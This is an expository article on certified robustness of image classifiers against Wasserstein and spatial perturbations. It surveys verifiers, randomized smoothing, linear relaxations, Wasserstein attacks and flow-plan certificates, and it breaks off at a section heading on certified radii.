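# Certified robustness to Wasserstein and spatial perturbations of images

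## What a robustness certificate proves

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "handwritten seven". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute a score for each label and return the label with the highest score. Someone who knows the network can often alter a correctly classified picture so that the network returns a different label, even though people see no difference. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

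Certified robustness is the part of machine learning that tries to rule out adversarial examples by proof. Most of its results concern changes that brighten or darken each pixel separately by a small amount. A smaller body of work covers changes that move pixel intensity a short distance, or that rotate, shift or warp the whole image. Its proofs mostly adapt methods developed for the pixelwise case, and they are hard to follow without knowing those methods.

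### The set of allowed changes

A robustness proof needs an exact definition of the set of altered pictures it covers, called the threat model. In most work this set is an l_p ball, which contains every picture whose pixel-by-pixel difference from the original has an l_p norm of at most ε, the ball's radius. The l_1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, the l_2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the l_∞ norm is the size of the largest change. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the l_∞ ball of radius 8/255 lets every pixel change independently by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps of an ordinary image file.

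Suppose a black picture, five pixels by five, has a white vertical bar one pixel wide down the middle. If the bar shifts one pixel to the right, anyone would say the picture still shows a bar, but five pixels have dropped from 1 to 0 and five others have risen from 0 to 1.

| Change to the picture | l_1 | l_2 | l_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change every pixel by 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Shift the bar by one pixel | 10 | 3.16 | 1 |
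| Erase the bar | 5 | 2.24 | 1 |

In l_1 and l_2, erasing the bar is a smaller change than moving it by one pixel. In l_∞, both changes have the largest possible size. Any l_p ball big enough to contain the shifted bar therefore also contains the empty picture, and no useful classifier gives the same answer to both, so enlarging the ball does not help. Including the shift without the empty picture requires a differently shaped set, such as a ball in the 1-Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far intensity moves, or the set of pictures that a given range of rotations or warps can produce.

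### Sound and complete

A certificate is a proof that a classifier's answer stays the same on every input in a fixed set. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness using the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the other labels. The network is robust at an image exactly when the smallest margin in the set is above zero, so certifying a network with known weights usually means proving that this smallest margin is positive.

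An attack bounds the same minimum from above by searching for a picture with a negative margin. Finding one proves that the network is not robust in that ball, but failing to find one shows very little, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out for attack-based audits in general. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues gave an early example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018). They attacked a picture of a handwritten eight with projected gradient descent, the standard attack, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that most hurts the correct score and pulls the result back into the ball. After 200 steps from each of 10 random starts, the network still labelled the picture "eight", but exhaustive search found a picture in the same ball that it labelled "two".

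A verifier is a program that looks for certificates. As defined in *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), it may return "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if the property holds whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless. Szász and colleagues point out that a program that runs an attack and returns "true" whenever the attack fails is complete, because it returns "true" for every robust image, but it is badly unsound. Most methods in this field are sound and incomplete.

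The usual summary is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies for the stated perturbation set. Suppose a network labels 85 of 100 test images correctly, an attack breaks 15 of those 85, and a sound verifier certifies 60. The certified accuracy is 60%, and the true share of images classified both correctly and robustly is between 60% and 70%. The network may be robust on the ten undecided images without the verifier being able to prove it, or it may be vulnerable to perturbations that the attack didn't find.

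Soundness proofs usually assume that the network computes with real numbers, but actual networks round after every operation. Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can be sound for real-number arithmetic and unsound for rounded arithmetic. They also built networks with hidden behaviour, triggered by the order or precision of the arithmetic, that misled every verifier they tested. The danger looks small for networks that haven't been deliberately sabotaged. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) searched three normally trained models for false certificates and found them only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search over ordinary 8-bit images found none at the radii people use. After Murray planted very large, mutually cancelling constants in one of the models, 24 of its 9,549 certified test images had a misclassified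 neighbour inside the certified ball.

Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. Troxell and colleagues built networks whose robustness they could prove on paper, ran five leading verifiers on them, and found several problems with numerical tolerances and one implementation bug.

### Randomized smoothing

A verifier proves with certainty that the trained network itself is robust. Randomized smoothing instead certifies a smoothed classifier built from that network, and the guarantee holds only with a stated level of confidence.

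The method starts from any classifier, called the base classifier, and builds a smoothed one from it. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, record the base classifier's answer, and imagine doing this for all possible noise. The smoothed classifier's answer is the label that comes up most often. Suppose that under this noise the base classifier returns the top label with probability at least p_A and every other label with probability at most p_B, where p_A is the larger. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed classifier then gives the same answer to every picture at an l_2 distance of less than

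R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. A perturbation just inside that radius could change one pixel's value by almost 0.64 on the 0-to-1 scale, or the values of a hundred pixels by almost 0.064 each.

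The reason is easiest to see with two labels. Altering the picture by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The prover knows only that the base classifier returns the top label on 90% of the original cloud, so the proof has to allow for the worst arrangement of labels consistent with that. This arrangement is a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with the other label on the side toward which the cloud shifts. The top label's share then falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the l_2 size of the change. In the worked case, a change of size 0.5 lowers the share from 0.90 to 0.61, and a change of size 0.64 lowers it to one half, where the top label no longer has a majority.

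A real classifier could have exactly that boundary, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone. The proof doesn't use any facts about the base classifier's internals, so the classifier can be any size. But the proof does depend on the noise. Gaussian noise added to pixels produces an l_2 ball, and a different threat model generally needs a different kind of randomness.

For a neural network nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the procedure estimates it by sampling:

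1. Classify a small batch of noisy copies (100 in the original experiments) and take the most frequent label as a guess at the smoothed classifier's answer.
2. Classify a large fresh batch (100,000) and count how often that label appears.
3. Turn the count into a lower confidence bound on p_A with the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard interval for proportions, at confidence 1 − α. The original experiments used α = 0.001.
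4. Set p_B to one minus that bound. If the bound on p_A is above one half, report the label and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

The second batch has to be fresh because the label that won the first count may have won partly by luck, and reusing the same samples would bias the bound upward. It has to be large because the radius is computed from the lower bound on p_A, not from the observed share of votes. About 90,300 votes out of 100,000 give a bound of 0.9 and the radius of 0.64 above, while 90 votes out of 100 give a bound below 0.8 and a radius below 0.42. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the bound is α^(1/n), where n is the number of samples, and this limits the radius to about 3.8σ.

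The confidence level applies to each image separately. With α = 0.001, the procedure has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of issuing a false certificate for a given image, which allows up to ten false certificates on average over a test set of 10,000. The certificate concerns the ideal smoothed classifier, whose answers must in practice be estimated from samples. Cohen and colleagues found that on the ImageNet photo collection, prediction abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples and on 1% with 10,000. An adversary who cannot flip the answer may still push the vote among samples close enough to a tie to force an abstention.

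This sampling is slow. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) puts the usual number of passes through the network at 10,000 to 100,000 per image. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate from the original timings that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics card. They instead train a second network to predict the vote in a single pass, then lower its predictions by a safety offset measured on held-out images. Certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of the sampled version, but the guarantee is weaker. Its probability covers the random choice of test image as well as the noise, so it holds for most images from the same source and gives less assurance about any particular image.

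### Intervals and linear bounds

Verifiers that work on the network itself must find a lower bound on the margin over the whole threat model. For example, take an image with two pixels and a network with two neurons. Let a and b be the changes to the pixels, each between −1 and 1 in units of the allowed radius. The first neuron computes a + b and the second computes a − b. Each then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to give the outputs h₁ and h₂. The wrong label's score is h₁ + h₂ and the correct label's score is a constant 3.5, so the margin is 3.5 − h₁ − h₂.

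Interval bound propagation, which Gowal and colleagues turned into a practical training method, computes a lowest and a highest value for every neuron in the network. This takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network, but the bounds are loose. In the example, a + b and a − b both lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 2. The wrong score is then at most 4 and the margin at least −0.5, which is too low to certify the prediction. In fact, h₁ and h₂ can't both reach 2, because the first requires b = 1 and the second b = −1, but the method bounds each neuron separately and misses this. Gowal and colleagues found that a network trained against its own interval bounds adapts until they become fairly tight, which is why the method remained in use despite being crude.

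Linear relaxation keeps the link between the neurons. On the range from −2 to 2, the straight line (z + 2)/2 is never below the ReLU of z. Substituting it for both neurons gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (a + b + 2)/2 + (a − b + 2)/2 = a + 2 ≤ 3.

The b terms cancel and the margin is at least 0.5, which certifies the network. In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the substitution backwards, layer by layer, choosing an upper or a lower line for each neuron according to the sign of its weight, until the bound is a linear function of the pixels alone. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) describes this method for ReLU and other activations. The last step is to minimise the linear function over the allowed perturbations. Over an l_p ball, the minimum is the function's value at the centre minus ε times the l_q norm of its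 coefficients, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The ball's shape directly affects only this step and the ranges for the neurons. The method therefore also works for other threat models, provided we can minimise linear functions over the set of allowed perturbations or over a larger set that contains it.

### Exact verification

If the correct score in the example is 2.5 instead of 3.5, the linear bound on the margin becomes −0.5 and no longer certifies robustness. The network is still robust, though, because h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 2.

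Mixed-integer programming closes the gap by treating each ReLU exactly. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, gave the formulation that later work builds on. Take a neuron whose input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, and whose output is h. Introduce a switch s that may only be 0 or 1, and require

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·s, h ≤ z − l(1 − s).

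These conditions force h = z when s = 1 and h = 0 when s = 0, so they encode the ReLU exactly. If s may also take fractional values, the conditions become a linear relaxation. In the example, a solver would consider the settings of two switches, find that the maximum wrong score is 2, and certify a margin of 0.5.

Branch and bound reaches the same answer by combining case splits with quickly computed bounds. If a + b is at most 0, then h₁ is 0 and the wrong score is at most 2, which settles that case. If a + b is positive, the linear bound is still 3, so the verifier splits again on the sign of a − b. In one case the wrong score is a + b, in the other it is 2a, and neither exceeds 2. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, showed how to include such splits in linear bound propagation on graphics cards without a separate linear-programming solver. According to Ladner, Kaulen and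 colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, methods of this type still perform best.

Each neuron whose input can be either positive or negative over the threat model may double the number of cases to check, and the general problem is NP-complete. The combinatorial-optimization survey puts the practical limit of mixed-integer formulations at a few thousand ReLU units. Tjeng and colleagues had verified networks with more than 100,000, but the inputs to most of those units kept one sign over the small perturbation balls they tested, so those units needed no binary variable. The difficulty depends mainly on how many units can still take either sign, and that number grows with the size of the threat model.

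A complete verifier is in effect incomplete when it runs out of time. Ladner and colleagues report running the contest's winning tool on six networks trained to be certifiable, with 10,000 test images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 checks. On one pair of networks for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the narrower network had a certified accuracy of 66.04% with 6.58% of checks unfinished, and the wider one had 60.28% with 14.33% unfinished. The true figure could therefore be as high as 72.62% for the narrower network and 74.61% for the wider one, so either could be the more robust.

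## Wasserstein distance between two images

The 1-Wasserstein distance, or W1, measures how much work it takes to rearrange the intensity of one image into that of another. It is also called the earth mover's distance, by analogy with shovelling one heap of earth into the shape of another. The definition requires both images to have the same total intensity, so the first step is to normalise each image by dividing every pixel value by the sum of all its pixel values. Each resulting value, called the pixel's mass, is that pixel's share of the image's total intensity, and the masses in each image add up to 1.

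Let x and x′ be two normalised images with n pixels each. A transport plan is a table Π whose entry Π_ij is the mass that goes from pixel i to pixel j. No entry is negative. Row i adds up to x_i, because all the mass at pixel i has to go somewhere, even if it stays put, and column j adds up to x′_j. A second table, the cost matrix C, lists the distance C_ij between pixels i and j, known as the ground distance. Then

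W1(x, x′) = the minimum over all transport plans Π of Σ_ij Π_ij C_ij.

This is a large linear program. Images in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so a transport plan between two of them has 784² = 614,656 entries.

A row of three pixels shows how W1 differs from an l_p norm. Changing (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0.4, 0.6, 0) moves 0.1 of mass by one pixel, while changing it to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) moves the same mass by two pixels. The l_1 difference is 0.2 both times, but W1 is 0.1 for the first change and 0.2 for the second. Images have no simple formula for W1, but in one dimension it can be computed without the linear program by taking the absolute change in total mass to the left of each boundary between neighbouring pixels and summing these changes. For the second change, the totals go from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.4 and 0.9, so W1 is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

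### The choice of ground distance

Papers use either the l_1 or the l_2 distance between pixels as the ground distance. The l_1 distance adds the horizontal and vertical steps, so diagonal neighbours are 2 apart, while the l_2 distance is the straight-line length, about 1.41 for the same pair. The l_1 distance between two pixels is between 1 and √2 times the l_2 distance, so W1 computed with l_1 is also between 1 and √2 times W1 computed with l_2.

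Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, prove their guarantees for the l_1 version of the distance. Under l_1, any move between two pixels can be split into steps between adjacent pixels without increasing the total distance, so they can describe a change by a local flow plan, a list of the net amounts sent between adjacent pixels. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) introduced W1 as a threat model for image classifiers in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, and they used l_2. Radii from the two papers have to be converted before they are compared, because a certificate of radius ρ under l_1 covers a radius of only ρ/√2, or about 0.71ρ, under l_2.

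### How W1 relates to the l_1 difference

If neighbouring pixels are one unit apart, the l_1 difference between two normalised images is never more than twice their W1. Levine and Feizi give a short proof. Take the cheapest plan, ignore the mass that stays where it is, and let M be the total mass that moves. A pixel's value changes by what arrives minus what leaves, so the size of the change is at most the sum of the two. Adding this up over all pixels counts each moving unit twice, once at its origin and once at its destination, so

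‖x′ − x‖₁ ≤ 2M.

Two different pixels are at least one unit apart, so when an amount M of mass moves between pixels, the total of mass times distance is at least M. M is therefore at most W1, and the l_1 difference is at most 2 × W1. For the first change to the three-pixel row, the l_1 difference is exactly 2 × W1.

W1 can be much larger than the l_1 difference. Some transport plan moves mass equal to only half of the l_1 difference, and no mass can travel farther than D, the longest distance between two pixels, so W1 is at most D/2 times the l_1 difference. For an MNIST digit under the l_1 ground distance, D is 54. Two images at the same l_1 distance from an original can therefore have W1 distances from it that differ by a factor of up to 54.

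A Wasserstein ball of radius ρ therefore lies inside the l_1 ball of radius 2ρ, so any proof for the l_1 ball also covers the Wasserstein ball. But this approach requires proving more than necessary, because the l_1 ball also contains images in which the same amount of mass has moved from one corner to the other.

### The cost of a shift or a rotation

If an image's last column is blank and everything moves one pixel to the right, the W1 distance between the original and shifted images is exactly 1. It is at most 1 because the plan that moves all the mass one pixel to the right has cost 1 × 1. The shift also raises the mass-weighted average column by 1. Any plan Π raises this average by the sum of Π_ij × (column of j − column of i), and the distance C_ij is never smaller than the difference in columns, so every plan has a cost of at least 1.

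Without the blank border, shifting the image would push some mass off the edge. If the border is wide enough, an image and its shift by k pixels are at a W1 distance of exactly k. The W1 distance between any two images is never less than the distance between their centres of mass.

If the white bar in the earlier example moves by one pixel, the normalised l_1 difference is 2 and W1 is 1. If it moves by two pixels, the l_1 difference is still 2, but W1 rises to 2. The empty picture, which was the problem case for l_p balls, has no mass to normalise, so it lies in no Wasserstein ball.

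Rotating an image by one degree, or about 0.0175 radians, moves a point r pixels from the centre by about 0.0175r pixels. With l_2 as the ground distance, the Wasserstein distance between the original and rotated images is therefore at most about 0.0175 times the average distance of the mass from the centre. This bound is about 0.10 for a digit whose ink lies six pixels from the centre on average, and about 0.21 for an evenly bright 32 × 32 image, where the average is 12.2 pixels. The Wasserstein distance may be smaller than the bound, because another transport plan may move the mass less far. For example, it is zero for an evenly bright disc rotated about its centre, because the image doesn't change.

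Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, measured the average W1 of such changes over whole test sets.

| Change | W1 on MNIST | W1 on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by 5% of the width | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shift by 10% | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Shift by 20% | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Rotation by 5° | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Rotation by 10° | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Rotation by 20° | 1.5 | 2.8 |
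| Gaussian blur, 3 pixels wide | 0.3 | 0.8 |

For the 5° rotations, W1 is 0.10 and 0.16 per degree, close to the estimates. The estimates are less accurate for shifts. On MNIST, shifts of 5%, 10% and 20% of the width are 1.4, 2.8 and 5.6 pixels, and the measured W1 values are about a quarter lower. W1 still grows roughly in proportion to the size of the change, whereas the l_2 difference levels off, going from 5.2 to 8.1 to 10.3 for the three MNIST shifts.

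### Attacking inside a Wasserstein ball

Wong and colleagues define their threat model as all images within W1 distance ε of the original. With a radius of 0.1, an attacker can move 10% of the image's mass by one pixel, or 5% by two pixels.

Projected gradient descent works for any ball, provided the attacker can pull a trial image w back to the nearest point inside. For an l_∞ ball this is trivial, since it only means trimming each pixel separately. For a Wasserstein ball it means finding an image z and a plan Π from x to z that minimise ½‖w − z‖² while the plan's cost stays at or below ε. With hundreds of thousands of variables, solving this exactly at every step was too slow. Wong and colleagues instead added an entropy term, (1/λ) Σ Π_ij log Π_ij, which favours plans that spread mass widely. The best plan then has the form

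Π_ij = exp(α_i) × exp(−ψC_ij − 1) × exp(β_j),

with one number α_i for each pixel of the original, one number β_j for each pixel of the result, and a single price ψ on distance. The algorithm goes round these in turn:

1. Choose α so that the rows of the plan add up to the original image.
2. Choose β so that the columns match an image close to the trial image.
3. Adjust ψ with a Newton step, to bring the plan's cost toward the limit.

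Projected Sinkhorn is a variant of the Sinkhorn iteration, a standard way to solve transport problems by rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix. To save time, the attack moves mass only within a 5 × 5 window around each pixel. On CIFAR-10, a projection took 30 to 40 iterations, each taking about 0.02 seconds for 100 images.

At radius 0.5, the attack fooled an ordinary MNIST network on half of the digits, and at radius 1 on 94%. Rounding every pixel to black or white first, which often weakens attacks on MNIST, barely helped. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network fell from 94.7% accuracy to 3% at radius 0.1. Adversarial training, which means training on attacked images, raised accuracy under attack to 76%. A network trained to be certifiable against l_∞ changes of 2/255 fell only from 66% to 61%. All of these numbers come from a single attack, which turned out to be weak.

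### Dimmed and clamped images

Hu and colleagues found two mistakes in this set-up, one of which is in the definition. Normalising removes the overall brightness, so an image and a dimmed copy of it are at W1 distance 0, and every ball around the original contains the copy, however small the radius. When they divided all pixel values by 30, the adversarially trained MNIST model misclassified 86% of the test set. The original attack never dimmed images this way, because it always scaled its results back to the original brightness.

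The other mistake is in the algorithm. Moving mass can push a pixel above 1, the value of white. Attacks in l_p balls handle this by clamping, which sets values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0. This is harmless in an l_p ball because every pixel that clamping changes moves closer to its original value. In a Wasserstein ball, however, clamping destroys mass, and the normalised result can end up farther from the original image than it was before clamping. The first attack rarely left the ball because it typically used less than half of the radius it was allowed. When Hu and colleagues used a stronger attack, clamped images exceeded the radius by 50% on average and in some cases by more than 200%.

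Their corrected threat model, the constrained Wasserstein ball, is

B(x, ε) = {x′ : W1(x, x′) ≤ ε, ‖x′‖₁ = ‖x‖₁, and every pixel of x′ lies between 0 and 1}.

The second condition keeps the total brightness fixed, and the third makes clamping unnecessary. Hu and colleagues added the pixel range as another constraint in the Sinkhorn rounds. As expected, this change alone made the attack slightly weaker, raising the average radius needed to break a standard MNIST model from 0.443 to 0.460. The original attack also took small steps based only on the sign of the gradient at each pixel. They then switched to the gradient's actual proportions, with steps that could change a pixel by up to 6% of the total mass, which cut the average radius to 0.135. The run took 38 minutes, compared with 34 for the original attack.

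### Stronger attacks

The entropy term was also a problem because it kept perturbations well inside the allowed radius. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, ran projected Sinkhorn with a radius of 0.5 on 100 MNIST digits and found that the exact W1 distance between the original and perturbed images averaged 0.11.

Their own attack searches over transport plans instead of images. The attacked image is the column sums of the plan, so the network's gradient passes directly to the plan's entries. The projection then has a single hard constraint, the limit on total transport cost, which the algorithm replaces with a penalty on distance weighted by λ. For a given λ, each row of the plan becomes a separate problem with an exact solution. The algorithm raises λ if the resulting plan exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise, and fifteen halvings of the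 search interval are enough. A final correction restores the pixel range. Without it, one batch of digits contained pixels at four times the value of white.

At radius 0.005, this attack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 3.4% accuracy. Projected Sinkhorn left it at 65.6% with its best workable settings and at 85.7% with the original ones. Adversarial training had made the MNIST model of Wong and colleagues robust only to the particular algorithm used in training. At radius 0.1, the model had 95.0% accuracy against that algorithm and 1.1% against the exact attack, while an ordinary network kept 63.4%. Wu and colleagues trained a new MNIST model against a fast attack of their own, and it kept 59.7% accuracy at radius 0.5 against the strongest attack they tried.

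In *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021) ran gradient descent on local flow plans. They reported an attack about 160 times faster than that of Wong and colleagues, with perturbations about 1.2 times as large. They describe these as first experiments without a thorough evaluation.

### Brightness and colour

Every image in the constrained ball has the same overall brightness as the original, so the ball excludes a copy that is 1% darker, even though nobody would notice the difference. A proof for W1 therefore gives no protection against changes in lighting. Protecting against both W1 perturbations and lighting changes requires certifying a larger set that contains both.

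Normalising also makes the radius relative to the image's total intensity. An average MNIST digit has the intensity of about 100 fully white pixels. An average CIFAR-10 photograph has the intensity of about 1,450 channel values at full strength, counting all three colour channels. At radius 0.01, an attacker can move the equivalent of one white pixel by one step in the digit, but more than 14 full channel values by one step in the photograph. This partly explains why networks on CIFAR-10 fail at much smaller radii than networks on MNIST, and why the radii on the two datasets aren't comparable.

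For colour images, Wong and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both adopt the convention that mass moves only within a colour channel, so a red pixel can't turn green, however large the radius. But mass can move differently in each channel, so an attacker can produce coloured fringes by shifting red to the right and leaving green and blue in place.

Papers differ in how they combine the colour channels. Levine and Feizi normalise all three together, so shifting a whole colour picture by one pixel gives a distance of 1. Hu and colleagues' printed formula normalises each channel separately and adds the three distances, so the same shift gives 3. However, they measured an average distance of 1.0 for small shifts on CIFAR-10, which fits Levine and Feizi's convention better than the printed formula. The printed formula is also undefined for a picture in which one channel is entirely black.

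### Is a small W1 a small visible change?

There is some evidence that W1 tracks how visible a change is better than l_p norms do. *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers* (2021) compared attacks on MNIST that minimise W1 with attacks that minimise l_2, and the W1 versions had fewer grey smudges around the digits. In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023) show two heartbeat recordings that look almost alike and have a small W1 but a large l_1 difference. They also show two altered recordings at exactly the same l_∞ distance from an original, although one looks plainly farther from it. Even so, their attack first pulls each trial recording into an l_∞ ball, partly to keep the changes inconspicuous.

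W1 limits only the total work, so an attacker can concentrate all of it in one place. At radius 0.1, an attacker can move the equivalent of ten white pixels in an average digit by one step each, which may be enough to close a small gap in a stroke. Wong and colleagues noticed that their perturbations followed the outlines of objects and attributed this to the Wasserstein metric, but Wu and colleagues traced it to the entropy term. That term makes each pixel spread its mass evenly over its neighbours, which cancels out in flat areas but not along edges. With an accurate projection, the perturbations are sparse and move only a few pixels.

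Conversely, some changes that people hardly notice produce a large Wasserstein distance. Shifting an image by one pixel gives a distance of 1, which is more than seven times the average radius at which Hu and colleagues successfully attacked a standard MNIST model, and 200 times the radius at which Wu and colleagues reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3.4%. Shifts and rotations were a large part of the case for using W1, but a W1 ball small enough for an ordinary network to withstand attack contains hardly any of them.

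Hu and colleagues tested whether adversarial training against Wasserstein attacks made models more robust to natural changes, and mostly it didn't. On MNIST digits shifted by 5% of the width, the adversarially trained model scored 91.2% and an ordinary one 97.8%. On CIFAR-10 it did better on rotations by 20° (70.6% against 64.1%), but the only clear success was against blur, where accuracy at the mildest level rose from 35.1% to 69.5%. They attribute the weak results to the training not reaching large enough radii. They also suggest restricting the threat model to smooth movements, because shifts and rotations move neighbouring pixels together, which a general transport plan need not do.

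The freedom to concentrate changes also makes proofs harder. Moving all the mass of one white pixel in an average digit to a dark neighbour changes the image by a Wasserstein distance of about 0.01. At radius 0.1, almost any single pixel on the edge of a stroke can drop to black, and almost any dark pixel beside it can rise to white, but they can't all do so at once. Interval bounds give each pixel a separate range and ignore this joint limit, so the box they start from also contains a digit with its strokes erased. Wong and colleagues showed that one part of a linear-relaxation proof, minimising a linear function over the ball, carries over to W1 with a simpler version of their Sinkhorn algorithm. They could not complete the proof because of the ranges for the neurons, and they left open whether an efficient verifier could avoid interval bounds.

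## Certificates built on flows of pixel mass

Two methods have produced certified W1 radii for image classifiers. Levine and Feizi used randomized smoothing in 2019, and Wegel and colleagues used ordinary verifiers in 2021. Both methods describe an altered image by the amounts of mass that neighbouring pixels exchange to produce it, rather than by its pixel values. The W1 distance is then the smallest l_1 norm of any such exchange, and researchers already had robustness proofs for l_1 balls.

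### From transport plans to local flow plans

A transport plan between two MNIST digits has 614,656 entries, one for every pair of pixels. Ling and Okada showed in 2007 that far fewer variables are enough when the ground distance is l_1. Their linear program has one non-negative variable for each ordered pair of adjacent pixels, which makes 3,024 for a digit. It minimises their sum, subject to the constraint that the mass leaving each pixel minus the mass arriving equals the pixel's old value minus its new one.

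The minimum is exactly W1. It can't be larger, because every move in a transport plan splits into as many single steps as its l_1 distance. It can't be smaller, because any set of single steps that turns one image into the other contains paths from pixels that lose mass to pixels that gain it. Each path is at least as long as the l_1 distance between its ends, so sending the mass directly moves it no farther.

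Levine and Feizi then combine the two directions. If a pixel sends 0.3 to its neighbour and gets 0.1 back, only the net 0.2 affects the image. A local flow plan δ therefore needs only one signed number per adjacent pair, or 1,512 numbers for a digit. Write Δ(x, δ) for the image that results from applying the plan δ to the image x. Its value at a pixel is

At each pixel, Δ(x, δ) equals the old value plus the net mass received from above and from the left, minus the net mass sent down and to the right.

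Their lemma states that

W1(x, x′) = the minimum of ‖δ‖₁ over all plans δ with Δ(x, δ) = x′.

Replacing two opposite flows with their net amount never increases the total. For example, flows of 0.3 and 0.1 in opposite directions add 0.4 to the total, while their net flow adds only 0.2. Conversely, any signed plan gives a solution of Ling and Okada's program with the same total, because each number's sign determines which of the two directed variables to use.

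Applying a plan δ and then a plan δ′ also has the same effect as applying δ + δ′. A plan never changes the total mass, because it only moves mass between neighbouring pixels. But it can take more mass from a pixel than the pixel has, which leaves a negative value.

### One plan in a row, many in a grid

In a single row of pixels, exactly one plan turns one image into another, because the amount that crosses each boundary must equal the drop in total mass to the left of it. For example, to turn (0.5, 0.5, 0) into (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), 0.1 must cross each boundary, so the plan is (0.1, 0.1). Its l_1 norm is 0.2, which is the W1 distance.

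In a two-dimensional image, many plans can produce the same change. Suppose 0.1 of mass must move from the top left to the bottom right of a square of four pixels. It can go through the top right, through the bottom left, or partly through each, and all of these plans have norm 0.2. Mass can also circulate around the square, which increases the plan's norm without changing the image. A 28 × 28 image has 729 such squares, and each adds an independent way to vary the plan.

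The l_1 distance between two arbitrary plans can therefore be much larger than the W1 distance between the images they produce. The lemma proves only that the shortest plan between two images has an l_1 norm equal to their W1 distance. This is enough for a certificate, provided that the classifier's output depends on the image and not on the plan used to describe it.

### The smoothing certificate

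Levine and Feizi's smoothed classifier adds random noise to every entry of the flow plan. In practice, it repeatedly draws a random plan, applies it to the image and classifies the result. The noise follows a Laplace distribution with scale b, which has density proportional to e^(−|z|/b) and standard deviation σ = √2 × b.

The proof represents each image by a plan that leads to it from a fixed reference image, such as a uniformly grey one. If x̃ is an altered image with W1(x, x̃) ≤ ρ, the lemma gives a plan from x to x̃ with norm at most ρ. Adding it to the plan for x gives a plan for x̃. Because plans are additive, the noisy copies of an image don't depend on which of its plans we use. The attack therefore shifts the distribution of noisy plans by at most ρ in the l_1 norm, and any l_1 certificate for Laplace noise applies.

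Levine and Feizi took theirs from earlier work by Lecuyer and colleagues. The joint density of the noise is proportional to e^(−‖z‖₁/b), so by the triangle inequality a shift of size ρ changes it by a factor of at most e^(ρ/b) at any point. The probability of any label can therefore grow or shrink by at most this factor. Suppose the top label has probability p on the original image, so that all other labels together have 1 − p. On the altered image, the top label keeps at least p × e^(−ρ/b), while no other label has more than (1 − p) × e^(ρ/b). The top label stays ahead as long as p/(1 − p) ≥ e^(2ρ/b), which gives

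ρ = (b/2) ln(p/(1 − p)) = (σ/(2√2)) ln(p/(1 − p)).

This radius is for the l_1 ground distance. To match the l_2 attack of Wong and colleagues, Levine and Feizi divide by a further √2 and report

ρ₂ = (σ/4) ln(p/(1 − p)).

With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.995, the odds p/(1 − p) are 199, their logarithm is 5.29, and the radius is 0.0132.

p has to be estimated by sampling. Levine and Feizi used 1,000 noisy copies to pick the label and another 10,000 to bound its probability from below with 95% confidence. Even if all 10,000 copies receive the same label, the lower bound is 0.05^(1/10,000), or about 0.9997, so no image can get a radius above 2.03σ. Each tenfold increase in the number of samples raises this maximum by only 0.58σ. The 95% confidence level is also lower than the 99.9% that Cohen and colleagues used for l_2 certificates, and it allows an average of up to 500 false certificates over a test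 set of 10,000 images.

### Certified radii on digits and photographs

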